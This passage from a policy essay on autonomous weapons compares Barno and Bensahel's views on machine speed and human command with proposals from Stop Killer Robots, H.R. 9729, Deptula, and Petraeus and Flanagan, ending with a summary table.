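Johnson worries about what happens when many fast systems interact. He borrows the idea of tight coupling from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a tightly coupled system, each part triggers the next without delay, so a failure can spread before anyone understands it. If both armies automate, each side's systems will react to the other's mistakes. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discusses the possibility of such a "flash war" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Each country's decision to automate could therefore look sensible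 and still leave both countries less safe.

Johnson cites the 2018 column only in passing, but he spends much of his article answering arguments like it. He argues that people who use Boyd to praise speed neglect "orientation", the experience and culture through which a commander makes sense of events. General Casey's failure in Iraq was a failure of orientation. Johnson concludes that AI makes human judgment more important at every level of command. Part of his case is out of date. He treats AI as narrow programs that cannot cope with anything new, whereas The Cipher Brief describes a 2026 Anthropic model, Mythos, that finds and exploits unknown software flaws with little or no human help. His point about coupling does not depend on AI having those limits, and may matter more as AI improves.

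### Can anyone supervise at machine speed?

ARI argues that keeping a human on the loop turns into rubber-stamping in practice, because people under time pressure check a machine's advice less. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot wait would be exempt.

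The exemption fits the missile example, where the operator had 2.5 seconds. For a planned strike, five seconds would make almost no difference. But ARI also writes that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot absorb and override a recommendation, so its own five-second minimum seems too short. ARI concedes that the rule would not guarantee real oversight, and it might even make a hurried click count legally as a decision.

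The Cipher Brief article is better on this point. A reviewer who cannot check the machine's work slows it down without making it safer. The article proposes either slowing the system or narrowing its task until a person can properly review its work, or admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the controls accordingly. More of the responsibility would then fall on the developers, testers and commanders who decided in advance what the machine could do. This would be a useful addition to Barno and Bensahel's argument because it covers what should happen if delegation becomes necessary.

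### What they have written since

Barno and Bensahel have written about drones several times since, but have not returned to that question. In *The Drone Beats of War* (2020), written after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, they warned that enemies would soon be able to kill American commanders in the same way. They wanted exercises in which senior officers "die" and subordinates take over, and they thought that even a revival of mission command might not decentralize authority enough. Decentralizing authority might also help with the problem of speed, although they do not present it as an answer to that problem. Letting a captain act without asking permission may save more time than a faster computer at headquarters, while keeping the decision with a person.

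The war in Ukraine turned Barno and Bensahel's attention to cheap drones. In *The Other Big Lessons That the U.S. Army Should Learn from Ukraine* (2022), they expected AI to make armies much easier to find and target by detecting subtle patterns of movement. Because helicopters might not survive, they urged the Army to buy more expendable drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they attack. They wanted these for close air support, which means attacking near one's own troops, among other jobs. Mistaken identification is especially dangerous in close air support, but they did not discuss who would approve the targets.

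*Drones, the Air Littoral, and the Looming Irrelevance of the U.S. Air Force* (2024) appears to be their latest text on the subject. The "air littoral" is the airspace from the ground up to several thousand feet, which drones had come to dominate in Ukraine. Barno and Bensahel argued that the Air Force could no longer protect soldiers from attack there, and pointed to the drone that killed three Americans at a base in Jordan that January. They again cited Hammes's estimates, by which the lifetime cost of one F-35A fighter would buy more than 15,000 Chinese attack drones. A reply in War on the Rocks objected that they had misunderstood how air forces gain control of the air, but that dispute has little to do with autonomy.

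They also mentioned Replicator, a Pentagon program to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years. They complained that thousands were too few and doubted that the program would succeed, but did not object to the autonomy. This does not show that they approve of machines choosing human targets, since the column was about numbers and people still fly most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control.

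Barno and Bensahel neither withdraw nor repeat the 2018 prediction in any of these texts, which show no evident change of view. They do not appear to have published anything on the question in 2025 or 2026. In 2024, they called most urgently for a reliable defense against massed small drones, a task in which seconds matter and the targets are usually machines.

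## Where they stand between a ban and rapid autonomy

Barno and Bensahel do not appear to have publicly supported or opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2018, they mentioned warnings about AI "in an unconstrained environment", but they did not say which constraints they would want. Their position among the current proposals therefore has to be inferred from what they wrote about speed, rivals and commanders.

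### A ban on machines that target people

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that would ban only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to the coalition's *Our policies*, the treaty would cover every weapon that detects a target with sensors and attacks it without an immediate human command. It would ban those that people cannot meaningfully control, for instance because nobody can limit where or how long they operate. It would also ban any weapon that uses sensors to target people, even under human control. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal if their users understood how they work and where they would operate. The treaty would probably allow the Navy's Phalanx gun, but it would ban a gun that shoots anyone who walks into a valley.

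The campaign's most basic objection is about dignity. Its policy brief *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that only humans can justifiably decide to kill, because a machine cannot recognize a human being as human or understand what it means to end a life. More accurate software would not answer this objection. But an artillery crew that shells a tree line does not recognize anyone in it either. The treaty would also let a machine pick out and destroy a tank, killing a crew it could no more recognize as human than it could a soldier on foot.

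The law of war gives a better reason to treat the tank differently. An enemy tank is nearly always a lawful target, but soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian can look like a fighter. The campaign doubts that machines will be able to tell these people apart, "at least in the near future". It quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which finds it "difficult to envisage" combat in which weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of violations. The campaign adds that even a machine that could tell people apart would lack the judgment to weigh civilian harm against military gain. Tests could show how well a machine does both tasks, and AI has improved quickly since the brief appeared in April 2025. So this argument supports a permanent ban less well than one that lasts until machines pass such tests.

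The third argument is that if an autonomous weapon kills someone unlawfully, it may be unclear which individual the victim's family can hold responsible. The commander may not have foreseen the error, and the programmers may have finished their work years earlier. The campaign also expects police to use these weapons, perhaps against protesters, which Barno and Bensahel do not discuss.

In November 2026, governments met in Geneva for a week under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Any one of the 128 countries that have ratified the convention can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on the last day, the draft no longer committed anyone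 to a binding treaty, but it still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and an hour and a half later both had been removed. The countries agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. But the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, also reports that countries agreed to two more years of discussion without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favorably.

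Supporters could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, where no single country has a veto. It would bind only the countries that joined, so it would not stop the race that Barno and Bensahel predicted unless America's rivals joined too. Even then, each side would have to check that the other was obeying. This is difficult because the same drone can wait for an operator or choose its own target, depending on its software, and inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles.

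Barno and Bensahel disagree with the campaign less than it first appears. They share its moral worry, and the campaign would allow the automatic defenses against rockets and drones that they have called for most firmly. But it would ban machines that target people outright, while Barno and Bensahel think an army might need them to survive.

### A legal duty of human command

Some members of Congress want to make named people responsible for what these weapons do. The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729) would apply whenever the US military uses force with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. The Pentagon would have to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending that use of force. Any decision to use such a system for an intentionally lethal purpose would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop".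 For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify every target with a second source or with data that did not come exclusively from AI. Missile defenses and other systems that intercept incoming weapons would be exempt. These requirements would add to Directive 3000.09.

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill on July 16, 2026, with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, according to Congress's record. The sponsors announced it the next day. It went to the House Armed Services Committee and appears to have gone no further. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027. The Senate has two related bills, Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* and Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

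The sponsors describe their bill in stronger terms than its wording supports. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), includes a statement that no machine should ever have the power to decide by itself to kill a person. But the word "or" in the bill means oversight alone would be enough, and the requirement applies to the decision to use the system, not to the choice of each target. A commander who sent out a drone to hunt enemy soldiers and watched it on a screen would arguably comply.

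The temporary five-year provision is stricter than the permanent one because it covers every target. It could therefore restrict the military more, since nobody can check a target that a weapon finds after the enemy has jammed its link. It could also apply at headquarters, because the bill doesn't define "AI-enabled system". If the term includes targeting software, officers would have to verify the targets the software proposes even when a person fires the weapon.

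Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defense technology company, support the bill's aim but worry that the military could turn it into a rigid rule that someone must approve every attack as it happens. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, they object that responsibility cannot come down to "who clicks last". They imagine a commander who sets the rules of engagement, the confidence level required to fire and the conditions for calling off the attack, then authorizes an autonomous system to attack armored vehicles for one hour inside a fixed area. They argue that this commander exercises more judgment than an operator who clicks last but has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm a result the machine has already produced.

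This is a good objection to a rule under which only the final click counts, but Wesley and Poynton concede that H.R. 9729 is not such a rule. Their evidence that machines identify targets better is weaker. They cite a retired general's recollection that a young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by identifying 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. The two percentages come from different tests, and a machine that can recognize a tank may not be able to recognize a man trying to surrender.

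Wesley and Poynton would set stricter rules for riskier uses. Weapons that select human targets or operate in populated areas would need the most direct human review, while weapons that attack military equipment in a bounded area could have more freedom. Commanders would also have to be able to supervise and stop every operation. Read strictly, that requirement would rule out weapons that keep attacking after they lose contact, and the ability to do so is one of the main reasons militaries want autonomy.

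Parts of H.R. 9729 fit Barno and Bensahel's emphasis on commanders. Naming the people who authorize and supervise an attack would make it harder for an officer to blame the software. The bill would also allow the responsible person to be a junior officer close to the fighting, which is in line with their "power down" proposal. The exemption for missile defense covers most of the automatic weapons they asked for in 2016.

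Barno and Bensahel would have more reason to doubt the five-year check. It would guard against commanders who accept an AI staff's targets too easily, but it would also use up some of the time their staff proposal was meant to save. It could also become another of the impossible requirements that their 2016 report warned officers falsely claim to meet. If a unit has two minutes to verify a target and the second source takes ten, some officers will record the check as done anyway. Beyer's bill would require the Pentagon to report to Congress within a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. That report might reveal such problems if the officers answered honestly.

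### The case for more autonomy

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thinks a ban would lead to more deaths. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he bases part of his case on his command of the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The Iraqi military had placed anti-aircraft weapons beside sites that the law of war protects. He had his pilots drop guided bombs with no explosive in them, which destroyed the weapons by impact. He argues that autonomy will make attacks even more precise, so forces can use smaller explosives or none.

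People had chosen those targets, though, and accurate bombs would not have helped if they had chosen wrongly. Deptula's better argument is about how machines choose. They do not get tired, frightened or vengeful, and an unmanned aircraft can circle longer than a crewed one while it confirms a target. It can also let an enemy shoot first, because no pilot dies if it waits too long. This is the opposite of the argument from speed, because the added safety comes from being able to wait.

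Deptula uses the speed argument too, saying that the faster side will end the war sooner, with fewer deaths on both sides. Both arguments can be right about different situations. But a military that buys these weapons for their speed may not program them to wait. Deptula gives no test results to show how often they would hit the wrong people. He also claims that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select their targets, but a weapon can still select the wrong ones.

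Deptula thinks Russia and China would ignore a ban and the United States would obey it. He would accept international guidelines and shared testing practices, and would otherwise rely on deterrence. Barno and Bensahel share his fear of falling behind and his interest in unmanned aircraft the military can afford in large numbers. They differ on what those aircraft are for. Deptula wants them to fly with crewed fighters and make up for a shrinking fleet, whereas Barno and Bensahel have questioned spending so much on those fighters. He also treats the morality of delegation as a concern that good design can address, while they called it a peril.

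David Petraeus, a retired Army general, and Isaac Flanagan predict a larger change in their Foreign Affairs essay *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026). They expect machines to fight in formations as large as a battalion, coordinating without human help. In their view, the side that waits for human approval "will lose". Their main evidence comes from Ukraine, where operators launch drones knowing that jamming will cut the link within minutes, and onboard software increasingly takes over.

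Their evidence also shows that much of this autonomy is still to come. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only unmanned systems, and infantry later took the ground. But people steered those machines by watching shared video. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, compared with millions that are remotely controlled.

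Petraeus and Flanagan would keep commanders, who would set the area, time limit, permitted targets and stopping conditions before a mission. Machines might attack armored vehicles in a certain corridor, for example, but need human confirmation for any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school. A jammed drone cannot receive confirmation, so the rule protects these places only if the drone holds fire by default. The rule would leave little room for autonomy in a city, where a hospital or school is seldom far away. Petraeus and Flanagan would also leave decisions about escalation and political purpose to people. They do not say whether a formation may hunt individual soldiers as freely as vehicles.

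Barno and Bensahel could have written much of Petraeus and Flanagan's essay. Petraeus and Flanagan think new doctrine and better-educated officers matter more than the number of drones. They complain that NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise doctrine while Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, and they want units to test provisional guidance in the field. In *Adaptation under Fire*, Barno and Bensahel are just as impatient with slow institutions and have the same respect for troops who experiment. According to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), Petraeus and Flanagan warned in May that the $54.6 billion the Pentagon wanted for autonomous warfare would be wasted without such doctrine. They had also complained in March that no major command was responsible for developing it. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September may address that complaint.

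Barno and Bensahel are less sure than Petraeus and Flanagan, since they wrote only that removing humans "may" become necessary. The deeper tension is between mission command and limits set in advance. Mission command works because a subordinate who knows the aim can notice when the orders no longer make sense. Petraeus and Flanagan compare programming a formation to delegating to trusted subordinates, but they want commanders to spell out beforehand what the machines may and may not do and how they should react to the unexpected. Barno and Bensahel's book argues that militaries always predict the next war wrongly, and limits written before a battle are a prediction about that battle. Barno and Bensahel have not made this argument for caution themselves, and it applies less to a one-hour mission in open country than to a formation that fights out of contact for days.

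On how to prepare, then, Barno and Bensahel are closest to Petraeus and Flanagan, while their moral language is closer to the campaign's.

| Position | May a machine choose whom to kill? | Who answers for it? | What rule is wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | No | A human must, but it may be unclear which one | A treaty banning weapons that target people or escape human control, and regulating the rest |
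| H.R. 9729 | Yes, if a person oversees or approves the decision to use it; a target check applies for five years | Named commanders and operators | A US law on top of Directive 3000.09 |
| Deptula | Yes, if its design follows the law of war | Names no one in particular; cites the directive's duties for those who authorize and operate weapons | Existing law and international guidelines, with no ban |
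| Petraeus and Flanagan | Yes, within limits a commander sets; silent on people as distinct from vehicles | Commanders | Military doctrine and training; silent on a treaty or new law |
| Barno and Bensahel | It "may become necessary", at moral peril | Silent | Silent |
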